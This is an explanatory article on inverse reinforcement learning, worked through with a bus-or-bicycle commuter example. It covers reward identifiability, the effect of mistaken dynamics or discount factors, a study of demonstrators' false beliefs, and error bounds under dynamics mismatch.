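# How errors in the assumed dynamics or discount factor affect inverse reinforcement learning

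## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about the world

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. The learner, an algorithm, observes a demonstrator, usually a person, and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to everything that can happen, high for what the demonstrator seeks and low for what the demonstrator avoids. To do this, the learner has to assume how actions change the world and how heavily the demonstrator discounts the future. Neither assumption will be exactly right outside a toy problem, so it matters whether a small error about how the world works leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

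How much a mistake in the assumed dynamics or discount factor matters depends on what one holds fixed. Some researchers have proved bounds under which the resulting error shrinks along with the mistake, but Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild mistakes can lead to very large errors.

Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by observing optimal control, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave IRL its standard formulation in 2000. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the machine-learning and economic traditions, Rawat and Rust describe Google Maps as the largest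 published application of IRL they know of. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

How much a wrong reward matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish imitation from the study of preferences. An engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert can accept a wrong reward if the robot still copies the expert well, but someone who wants to learn what a person cares about needs the reward itself to be right.

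### A commuter's choice

IRL usually models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. The process consists of states, actions, a transition function τ (the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a), a reward R(s,a,s′) for each transition, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states.

Suppose a commuter travels by bus or bicycle each morning. The bus is usually punctual and costs a little money, while the bicycle is reliable but tiring. The commuter greatly values arriving early, which leaves a quiet half hour for coffee.

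| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | bus | early | 0.8 | −1 |
| home | bus | late | 0.2 | −1 |
| home | bicycle | early | 1 | −3 |
| early | carry on | done | 1 | 10 |
| late | carry on | done | 1 | 0 |

Home is the only state where the agent has a choice, and nothing more happens after "done". Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, so that a reward one step away is worth 0.9 times as much as the same reward now.

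A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, such as taking the bus on 55 per cent of mornings. The return of one morning is the discounted sum of its rewards, which is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 if the bus is punctual and −1 if it is late. A policy's expected return is its average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The policy ordering ranks all policies by expected return.

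The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. A star marks the best achievable version of each, and the two fit together in the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV\*(s′)], with V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s,a) in s.

For the commuter, V\*(early) is 10 and V\*(late) is 0. The bus is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10) = 6.2, and the bicycle −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6.0. The bus is the better choice, but the bicycle would be better if the bus were punctual less than about 78 per cent of the time.

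### Three models of the demonstrator

A learner also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about which policy a demonstrator with a given reward would follow. Three are standard.

Under the optimality model, which Ng and Russell used in 2000, the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q\*. This commuter would take the bus every day.

People are less consistent than that, and the Boltzmann-rational model allows for it:

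π(a|s) = exp(βQ\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s,a′)), summing over all actions a′.

Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance of being chosen. The commuter takes the bus on 55 per cent of mornings when β = 1 and on 88 per cent when β = 10. Most authors call β a temperature, but *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) more accurately calls it an inverse temperature, because a higher β makes choices less random.

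In the maximal causal entropy (MCE) model, randomness is part of the objective. The demonstrator maximises

E[Σ γᵗ(R(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ)))],

where H is the entropy of the choice in that state, zero for a certain choice and largest for an even spread, and α is its weight. The solution has the same exponential form, with "soft" values in place of the optimal ones:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/α)

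Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)], V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α).

For the commuter this again gives 55 per cent when α = 1, because no further choices follow the first. The Boltzmann-rational and MCE models can differ when further choices do follow. Suppose a traveller can change trains at either of two stations. At the first, both onward trains are worth 5. At the second, one is worth 5.5 and the other is worth nothing. A Boltzmann-rational traveller will lean towards the second station, which has the best train. But with α = 1 the soft values are 5.69 and 5.50, so an MCE traveller leans towards the first, where picking the wrong train by mistake loses nothing. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend MCE on similar grounds, arguing that someone with limited powers of planning may well prefer a direct train to a faster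 route with connections to miss.

Economists reached the same formula from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always chooses optimally, but partly on the basis of factors the analyst cannot see, such as rain or a flat bicycle tyre. The choice therefore looks random to the analyst. Under suitable assumptions about those hidden factors, the choice probabilities match those of MCE exactly.

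Whichever model the learner adopts, τ and γ are already inside it, because no one can compute a Q-function without them.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even a perfect record of behaviour does not fully determine the reward, because different rewards can lead to the same policy, and further observation of that policy cannot distinguish them. Three changes to a reward matter most for what follows.

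**Potential shaping.** Pick any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. Let Φ be 5 for "early" and 0 elsewhere. The commuter now receives an advance of 4.5 on the way to an early arrival, and pays back 5 one step later:

bus: 0.8 × (3.5 + 0.9 × 5) + 0.2 × (−1) = 6.2
bicycle: 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.0

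Both totals are unchanged. The advance and the repayment cancel only when the discount factor is 0.9, because 5 × 0.9 = 4.5.

**S′-redistribution.** Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues introduced this one. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. Raise the reward for a punctual bus from −1 to 0, and lower the reward for a late one from −1 to −5:

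before: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1
after: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1

Here the cancellation depends on τ. If the bus were on time only 70 per cent of the time, the second line would be −1.5. Rewards for impossible steps, such as arriving late by bicycle, can take any value.

**Positive scaling.** Multiply every reward by the same positive number, say 2:

bus: 2 × 6.2 = 12.4
bicycle: 2 × 6.0 = 12.0

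The ranking stays the same, though a Boltzmann-rational commuter with β = 1 would now take the bus on 60 per cent of mornings instead of 55. Doubling β would have had the same effect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that if an entropy-regularised demonstrator, like those of MCE, is more or less random than the learner supposes, it behaves like a demonstrator with a rescaled reward. If the learner is wrong only about randomness, the ordering of policies therefore doesn't change.

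Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that, for a given τ and γ, two rewards have the same policy ordering exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling all preserve the ranking of policies. Along any path the shaping terms telescope, and their discounted sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. Redistribution does not change the expected reward of any action, and scaling multiplies all expected returns by the same factor. Conversely, two rewards that rank all policies alike can differ only by these three changes, because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward. It is the sum of each step's reward times the discounted frequency with which the policy takes that step. After rescaling, two such rewards must agree wherever those frequencies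 can vary between policies. Any remaining difference lies in directions that no policy can influence, and shaping and redistribution account for all of those.

Skalse and colleagues showed that a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy determines the reward only up to shaping and redistribution. A learner with the right model, τ and γ will therefore recover the right policy ordering, even though it cannot recover the reward itself.

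The optimality model narrows down the reward much less. If the commuter could also take a taxi but took the bus every morning, the learner could infer that the bus is at least as good as the other two options, but not whether the taxi is better than the bicycle. A constant reward would also fit these choices, because it makes every action optimal.

### Solving for the reward

For MCE one can write down every reward that fits. Assume that the reward depends only on state and action, which loses nothing while τ stays fixed, because one can always average R(s,a,s′) over the next state. The formula for V(s) turns the MCE policy into

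π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α).

Taking logarithms gives α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s,a) by R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] and rearranging gives

R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Cao and colleagues proved that V in this formula can be replaced by any function of the state, and the resulting reward will have that function as its soft value and π as its MCE policy. The proof substitutes the reward back into the equation for V. The chosen function solves this equation because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, and it is the only solution when γ is below 1.

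Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The commuter's process has five state–action pairs, so there are five unknown rewards. The observed behaviour supplies one number, the 55 per cent, which leaves four unknowns, one for each state. Changing V amounts to potential shaping, averaged over next states.

Putting in the commuter's actual soft values (6.80 for home, 10 for early, 0 for late) returns the rewards in the table:

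bus: log 0.55 + 6.80 − 0.9 × 8 = −1
bicycle: log 0.45 + 6.80 − 0.9 × 10 = −3

Setting V to zero everywhere is equally legitimate. The reward is then α log π(a|s), which Rawat and Rust offer as a trivial estimate that fits perfectly. Under this reward, the commuter likes doing whatever the commuter does, so the predicted behaviour stays the same even when the bus service changes. If the bus became punctual only half the time, the true reward implies that bus trips would fall to about 8 per cent of mornings, but the trivial reward still implies 55 per cent.

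Better statistical methods have not removed the ambiguity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the premise that behavior in one environment identifies the reward only partially. Cao and colleagues proved that also observing behavior under the same reward with a second discount factor, or with sufficiently different dynamics, can determine the reward up to an additive constant, provided the learner knows both environments.

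Now for the learner's mistakes. Both τ and γ appear in the last term of the formula, τ through the expectation and γ as its multiplier. Suppose the learner believes that the bus is punctual 90 per cent of the time instead of 80, and suppose, generously, that it has somehow hit on the commuter's true V. The inferred reward for taking the bus is then

log 0.55 + 6.80 − 0.9 × 9 = −1.9

instead of −1. Used in the real world, with its 80 per cent bus, this reward makes the bus worth 5.3 and the bicycle 6.0. The ranking has flipped. A mistake about γ enters the same way: with 0.8 in place of 0.9, the inferred rewards are −0.2 for the bus and −2.0 for the bicycle, and at the commuter's real discount factor the two options tie.

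The error of 0.9 in the first case is the discount factor (0.9) times the mistake in the probability (0.1) times the difference in value between arriving early and arriving late (10). If the difference in value between states is limited, the error stays proportional to the mistake. Observed behaviour does not set such a limit, because the value function V can be chosen freely.

A good fit also doesn't show that the assumed τ and γ are correct, because the formula yields a reward for every combination of τ, γ and a policy that gives each action some probability. Learners that assume 70, 80 or 90 per cent for the bus can all reproduce the commuter's behaviour exactly.

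### Whose dynamics?

So far we have assumed that the commuter knows exactly how punctual the bus is. People often do not know such things, so we must distinguish three transition functions, any two of which can differ: the true one, the one the demonstrator believes in (the internal dynamics), and the one the learner assumes.

- True and believed: a driver brakes as if the road were dry, and skids on ice.
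- True and assumed: the learner works from last year's timetable, while the buses and the commuter have moved on to the new one.
- Believed and assumed: the learner uses correct physics to interpret a player who misjudges how a ball will fly.

The first and third examples follow *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), which cites a classic finding that people's intuitions about projectiles are closer to Aristotelian impetus theory than to Newtonian mechanics. The paper mainly argues that an action can look like a mistake in the real world and still be nearly optimal in the world as the person imagines it.

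The inversion formula should use the dynamics the demonstrator believes, because the demonstrator planned with them. Suppose the bus is punctual 80 per cent of the time but the commuter thinks the figure is 70. The commuter then values the bus at 5.3 and the bicycle at 6.0, and takes the bus on only 33 per cent of mornings. A learner that uses the true figure, and again has the right V, infers a reward of −1.9 for the bus. This is the same wrong number as before, because the learner's probability is again 0.1 above the commuter's. The learner interprets the commuter's distrust of the timetable as a dislike of buses. An assistant acting on that reward would send the commuter off by bicycle, even though the commuter's own preferences, combined with the true punctuality, favour the bus.

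When the demonstrator is mistaken about the dynamics, a learner that shares the mistake can infer the right reward, and a learner with a perfect model of the world can infer the wrong one. The true dynamics matter later, when someone uses the inferred reward to choose actions.

Reddy and colleagues note that most IRL algorithms assume the demonstrator's internal dynamics match the real ones, and learn incorrect rewards when the two differ. Economists make the same assumption, which they call rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. The assumption is practical because, with enough data, a learner can estimate the true dynamics τ by counting how often each action leads to each state. But those counts don't show what the demonstrator expected to happen. More data of this kind brings the assumed dynamics closer to the true ones, which helps only if the demonstrator's beliefs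 are also accurate.

Researchers can instead fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis servers that assigns a reward of 1 to winning the game and 0 to losing it, then infers the players' beliefs about their chances from where they aim.

The dynamics have three versions, the world's, the demonstrator's and the learner's, but the discount factor has only the last two because the world has no discount factor of its own. The learner therefore can't estimate it by counting outcomes, as it can with transition probabilities. In economics, analysts often treat the discount factor as known in advance.

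## 1994 to 2018: the discount factor and the demonstrator's beliefs as unknowns

The first IRL algorithms treated the transition function and the discount factor as facts the learner already had. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a list R with one number per state. Let P be the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's own actions, and Pₐ the table for some other action a. The demonstrator's values satisfy V = R + γPV, which rearranges to V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

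(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the short proof. The demonstrator collects R(s) whichever action it takes in s, so only the values of the next states can make one action better than another. The demonstrator's actions must therefore lead to next states at least as valuable as those that another action a leads to, which is the condition PV ≥ PₐV.

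R is the only unknown here. The assumed τ and γ are the coefficients, so changing them changes which rewards qualify. For a commuter who takes the bus every day, the condition is that the bus's immediate reward exceeds the bicycle's by at least γ × 0.2 × (the value of arriving early rather than late). A learner that assumes a lower γ will accept rewards it would otherwise have ruled out.

By 2000, economists had already asked what happens when γ is unknown as well.

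### Why choices do not reveal the discount factor

Rust (1994), in *Structural estimation of markov decision processes*, proved that choices alone do not determine the discount factor in a dynamic discrete choice model. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that an analyst who knows every choice probability and every transition probability must still fix the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden factors that make choices look random, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action. However the analyst fixes them, exactly one set of remaining rewards reproduces the data.

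These results also apply to IRL because the same reward and discount factor produce the same policy in the economists' standard model and in MCE, as *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) confirms.

A two-period version of the commute shows why γ drops out. This time the commuter has a choice on reaching the office: have a coffee or go straight to the desk. Take the desk as the reference action and set its reward to 0. In the MCE model with α = 1, the log of an action's probability is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so

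V = −log π(desk).

Suppose the commuter goes straight to the desk on 10 per cent of early arrivals and 50 per cent of late ones. Then V(early) is 2.30 and V(late) is 0.69, a gap of 1.61. Suppose also that the commuter takes the bus, which is punctual 80 per cent of the time, on exactly half of all mornings. The bus and the bicycle must then have equal Q-values:

r(bus) + γ(0.8 × 2.30 + 0.2 × 0.69) = r(bicycle) + γ × 2.30

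r(bus) − r(bicycle) = γ × 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.32γ.

That equation has two unknowns, the discount factor and the difference in immediate reward. If γ is 0, the commuter finds the two rides equally pleasant and doesn't care what happens afterwards. If γ is 0.9, the commuter prefers the bus ride by 0.29 but worries about being late. Both cases produce the same behavior, and for every γ in between, some reward difference does too. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski (1993) with the general result that any dynamic model of this kind fits the data exactly as well as a static one with a discount factor of zero.

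The two explanations predict different behaviour if the bus service changes. If the bus became perfectly punctual, the commuter with γ = 0 would still take it on 50 per cent of mornings, but the commuter with γ = 0.9 would take it on 57 per cent. A learner that has only seen the old service cannot tell which prediction is correct.

Researchers usually set the discount factor to a plausible value such as 0.95, according to Abbring and Daljord (2018) in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They point out that estimated discount factors vary substantially between populations and kinds of choice, so a value that suits one application may be quite wrong in another.

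### What an exclusion restriction adds

To separate the discount factor from the reward, an analyst has to assume that something changes the future consequences of an action without changing its immediate reward. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction.

Suppose roadworks on some mornings cut the bus's punctuality from 80 to 30 per cent, and the commuter knows about them in advance. The fare and the seats are the same as ever, so the analyst assumes that r(bus) − r(bicycle) is too. The log odds of taking the bus (the log of its probability divided by the bicycle's) equal the difference in Q-values, and subtracting one kind of morning from the other removes the immediate rewards:

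change in log odds = −γ × 0.5 × 1.61 = −0.80γ.

If bus trips fall from 50 to 33 per cent of mornings, γ is about 0.9, and if they fall only to 40 per cent, γ is 0.5. If they don't fall at all, γ is 0, which means the commuter ignores the future.

The calculation still assumes that the reward for going to the desk is 0, whether the commuter arrives early or late. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes fixing a reference action's reward in each state as a standard way to determine the other rewards. But suppose being late lowers the reward for both coffee and desk by 1. The commuter's choices at the office stay the same, because the penalty applies to both options, but the true gap in value between early and late rises from 1.61 to 2.61. If the true γ is 0.5, roadworks reduce bus trips to 34 per cent of mornings. An analyst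 who sets the desk reward to 0 in both cases will still use a gap of 1.61, and will infer a γ of 0.81 instead of 0.5.

Magnac and Thesmar's own restriction has a similar difficulty. They assume that a "current value" is equal in two states. This is the difference in value between taking an action now and the reference action next period, and taking the reference action in both periods, with optimal choices afterwards in both cases. Under their assumption, the equation for γ is linear and has one solution, provided the future consequences differ between the two states. Abbring and Daljord object that such an assumption is hard to justify in applications, because the current value already contains discounted future rewards. Researchers who argue that roadworks or a future price rise affect only the future are making a claim about immediate rewards alone.

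Abbring and Daljord therefore impose the restriction on immediate rewards directly, and find that it does not always identify a single discount factor. In one example with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data and satisfy the same restriction. This can happen because γ now affects both how much the demonstrator cares about the next period and how much the possible next periods differ in value, since their value includes discounted rewards from later periods. A demonstrator who cares little about a large difference can therefore make the same choices as one who cares a lot about a small difference.

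They prove that, under mild conditions, only finitely many discount factors fit if one excludes values arbitrarily close to 1. In a process with a last period, the number of solutions is at most the number of periods left after the earlier of the two choices being compared, which is why the two-period commute had only one solution.

Some infinite processes also have a single solution. The best-known example comes from Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses. Each month Zurcher could keep running a bus or replace its engine, which reset the mileage to zero. What happens after a replacement doesn't depend on the old mileage, so the second effect of γ disappears. The analyst still needs two mileages at which running the bus costs the same, and Abbring and Daljord concede that this assumption may be questionable.

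American drug insurance is a more natural example. In data that Abbring and Daljord describe, patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then 100 per cent up to $5,726. A patient who ignores the future buys as usual until the price jumps, while one who looks ahead starts economising earlier, even though the current price of a prescription hasn't changed and the drug presumably does the same good.

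Exclusion restrictions also make the model testable. Every γ fits the data without a restriction, but once one is imposed there may be no γ that fits, in which case the analyst learns that some assumption is wrong. A false restriction can also fit perfectly, however, and it then generally produces the wrong γ and the wrong rewards. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses two discount parameters to model people who give extra weight to the present, so it needs at least two restrictions to identify them.

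### Demonstrators with mistaken beliefs

All these calculations assume rational expectations, which here means that the commuter knows how punctual the bus is. In the 2010s several groups of computer scientists tried to relax such assumptions.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) recounts how Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman studied what they called ignorant, inconsistent agents. They used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. Evans and his colleagues showed that a learner that treats every deviation from the optimum as random noise can badly misjudge the preferences of someone who keeps making the same mistake. Random errors average out over many observations, but such a learner can mistake a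 repeated error for a preference.

In 2013, Matthew Golub and colleagues studied brain–machine interfaces, which let a user control a device through neural activity. Their method estimates the user's internal model of the dynamics from attempts at control. Reddy and colleagues note that the method requires linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward, and that it is designed around the delay before the user gets sensory feedback.

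Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimated the reward and the dynamics together to cope with scarce data. Demonstrators mostly visit the states they like, so their records contain few transitions from other states. But their choices also carry information about the dynamics, because a demonstrator who avoids an action presumably expects it to turn out badly. Using both sources, they obtained more accurate rewards and transition functions from fewer samples on a synthetic process and a transfer task. This works only if the demonstrator's expectations are right, and Reddy and colleagues point out that the algorithm constrained beliefs to equal the real dynamics.

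Without that constraint, an algorithm that estimates the reward and the believed dynamics together makes the observed actions more probable in two ways, according to *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It raises the reward for those actions, and it alters the believed dynamics so that the actions seem to lead to better outcomes. Both adjustments improve the fit, so without further constraints the algorithm cannot distinguish a high reward from false optimism about the dynamics.

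### Learning the beliefs first

Reddy and colleagues avoided this problem by first inferring the internal dynamics from the person's behavior in tasks with known rewards. They then held those dynamics fixed and inferred the reward in a new task.

Since observed outcomes don't reveal what the person expected, Reddy and colleagues use only the states and actions, and connect them to the expectations through the soft Bellman equation. For each training task i, with known reward Rᵢ, they define the error

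δᵢ(s,a) = Qᵢ(s,a) − E[Rᵢ(s,a,s′) + γVᵢ(s′)],

where the expectation uses the unknown internal dynamics. Every task has its own Q-function, but all tasks share the same internal dynamics. The algorithm then looks for the Q-functions and dynamics that minimise

−Σ log πᵢ(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s,a)².

The first sum is small when the Q-functions make the observed actions probable. The second sum is small when the Q-functions are the ones a person with those beliefs would compute. The constant ρ sets how heavily the algorithm penalises Q-functions that are inconsistent with the beliefs.

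The original commuter, whose rewards were −1 for the bus, −3 for the bicycle and 10 for arriving early, shows the idea in one line. Suppose the learner knows those rewards and sees the commuter take the bus on 33 per cent of mornings. The log odds are −0.7. If p is the punctuality the commuter believes in, then

(−1 + 9p) − 6 = −0.7, so p = 0.7.

The learner has recovered the commuter's pessimism about the bus, but only by assuming that the commuter is certain the bicycle arrives early. It can infer only the gap between the two probabilities from the choice, so 60 per cent for the bus and 90 per cent for the bicycle would fit just as well.

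Reddy and colleagues found that several internal dynamics often explain the same actions, and that this ambiguity is worst with a single training task. If a player is moving towards one target on a grid, the learner can explain any button press by supposing that the player expects the button to move them straight to the target. This explanation fails when the player presses the same button on the same square while aiming for different targets, because the button cannot lead directly to all of them.

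Their other remedy is a prior that keeps the beliefs close to reality. It assumes that the person pressed one button while expecting the real effect of another, or a mixture of several. This covers people who confuse the controls, but not every kind of mistake. For example, no mixture of the real bus (80 per cent) and the real bicycle (100 per cent) gives the commuter's 70 per cent.

### The gridworld test

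Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. The users moved around a seven-by-seven grid with four movement buttons, and any square could be the target. One user had the buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere, so that "left" might actually move down. Another had them mixed up differently in different places. Both planned almost perfectly given their beliefs.

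With 1,000 demonstrations per training task, the learned internal dynamics became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. The prior also helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but its effect varied when the mix-up changed from square to square.

Reddy and colleagues then tested reward inference on the user with the consistent mix-up. Standard MCE inference assumed that this user knew what the buttons did, and failed to learn the reward. The same algorithm recovered accurate rewards when it was given the learned internal dynamics. They judged accuracy by how much true reward a policy collected when it optimised the inferred reward. They also tried a version of Herman and colleagues' algorithm that estimated the reward and the internal dynamics together. It did better than chance but much worse than learning the internal dynamics first.

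This is clear evidence that wrong assumptions about beliefs can ruin reward inference, and that correcting them can repair it. But the conditions were favourable, because the simulated users chose their actions as the learner assumed and the mistake was large. The experiment doesn't show how reward inference degrades when someone's beliefs are only slightly wrong.

Another simulation used continuous motion instead of a grid. The user steered a point towards a target with arrow keys, believing that the keys set its velocity. The keys actually set its acceleration, so the point kept drifting past the target. The algorithm correctly inferred that the user assumed there was no inertia.

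### Twelve people and a lunar lander

To see whether real people behave like this, Reddy and colleagues recruited 12 participants to play Lunar Lander, a game where players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible flag locations was a separate training task, and each participant gave five demonstrations per task.

Seven parameters, including engine power and game speed, control the physics of the game. The researchers drew 100 random settings and fitted a probability distribution over them to find the physics under which people's play would make the most sense. Game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters, and the inferred speed was slower than the real one. A slower game has weaker forces, which fits the researchers' observation that people played as though they underestimated gravity and often hit the ground.

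To assist a player, the system used the inferred physics to predict where the player expected each button press to move the craft. It then fired the thrusters that would come closest to producing that result in the real game. This did not require information about which landing site the player had in mind.

Each participant played 45 episodes with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. With assistance, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. They also rated the game on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

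| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The last two rows show that, without help, players mostly felt the game obeyed their button presses but not their intentions. Assistance substantially improved the rating for intentions, but the change in the rating for actions was not statistically significant.

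The study gives stronger evidence that the inferred physics is useful than that the players believed in it. Their beliefs could not be observed directly, and the assisted craft moved 30 per cent more slowly on average, which might help players whatever they believe about gravity. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people may know the real dynamics but lack the mental capacity to plan with them at speed, and so plan with something simpler. Which explanation is true hardly matters for predicting actions. The study did not infer rewards from its human players, so the evidence that learned beliefs correct errors in reward inference comes from the simulations.

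### Why behaviour cannot settle both

The two-stage method needs tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm can in principle work without them, but learning the right internal dynamics then usually becomes too difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann had already shown that more computation alone would not remove this difficulty.

They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward and a planner that turns rewards into policies. The planner includes everything that affects how the person pursues the reward, such as false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. This is true because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward without assumptions about the planner. Observing the person in more environments may not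 help either, although it can resolve the ambiguity when the person plans well.

An obvious reply is that nobody would take such a planner seriously, and that the learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be:

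- The person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what the policy prescribes, and greedily collects it.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what the policy prescribes, and perversely seeks it out.

Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner also preserves the behaviour and barely lengthens the program. A preference for simplicity is therefore not enough even to distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite.

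They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. This is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. Program length depends on the programming language, and they acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Their result applies to languages in which simple operations, such as flipping a sign, have short programs.

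One might hope to escape by allowing only false beliefs and assuming that people otherwise plan as the MCE model says. The commuter shows that this isn't enough. The original commuter values an early arrival at 10, knows that the bus is early 80 per cent of the time and the bicycle always, and takes the bus on 55 per cent of mornings. Now imagine a commuter who hates arriving early, at −10, and wrongly believes that the bicycle is early only 60 per cent of the time:

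bus: −1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × (−10) = −8.2
bicycle: −3 + 0.9 × 0.6 × (−10) = −8.4

The difference is again 0.2, so this commuter also takes the bus on 55 per cent of mornings. The two commuters want opposite things from the journey, but a learner cannot distinguish them without information on what each believes about bicycles.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation cannot supply. They add that people must already share some of these assumptions, since we routinely judge what others want and often agree. Reddy and colleagues make such an assumption when they treat rewards as known. In Lunar Lander, they assumed that the players wanted to land safely between the flags. If a player had enjoyed crashing, the algorithm would still have fitted beliefs about physics to explain the crashes.

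## 2020 to 2022: bounds that grow in proportion to the error

By 2020, researchers knew that a badly wrong assumption about dynamics could ruin reward inference. They then asked how the damage depends on the size of the mistake. If the damage shrinks with the mistake, better models of people and their surroundings are worth building even though none will be perfect.

### Learning from someone in a different environment

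*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied a learner that watches a demonstrator in one environment and then has to act in another. An autonomous car, for example, might learn from someone driving a car that handles differently. The two environments have the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor, but the demonstrator's has dynamics τᴰ and the learner's has τᴸ. The demonstrator acts optimally under τᴰ. The learner doesn't know τᴰ and interprets the demonstrations as if they had happened under τᴸ.

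The learner records only how often the demonstrator visits each state, with later visits discounted. It ignores the demonstrator's actions, because two cars may need different steering to follow the same road. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the state. The learner then picks the policy with the most causal entropy among those that would produce the same visit frequencies in its own environment, and infers the reward for which this is the MCE policy.

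Viano and colleagues measure the mismatch by

d(τᴸ, τᴰ) = the largest value, over all s and a, of Σ |τᴸ(s′|s,a) − τᴰ(s′|s,a)|,

summing over next states s′. If the bus is punctual 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other, and nothing else differs, d is 0.2, because the probabilities of arriving early and arriving late each differ by 0.1. The largest possible value is 2.

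Let π₁ be the policy the learner would get from demonstrations in its own environment, and π₂ the policy it gets from demonstrations in the other one. Let J be the expected return in the learner's environment under the true reward, and Rmax the largest absolute reward. Then

|J(π₁) − J(π₂)| ≤ γRmax/(1 − γ)² × d(τᴸ, τᴰ).

The proof relies on matching visit frequencies, which determine the return when rewards depend only on states. So π₁ earns the same return as optimal behaviour in the learner's environment, and π₂ earns the same return as the demonstrator did in the other environment. The gap is therefore the difference between the best achievable returns in the two environments. At each step, a mismatch of d changes the expected future value by at most γ × d × Rmax/(1 − γ), and adding these changes over all future steps gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

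The argument requires a matching policy, but one may not exist. For example, if the learner's controls sometimes fail and the demonstrator's never do, the learner may be unable to visit the good states as often as the demonstrator did. Viano and colleagues give a system of linear equations for checking whether a match is possible.

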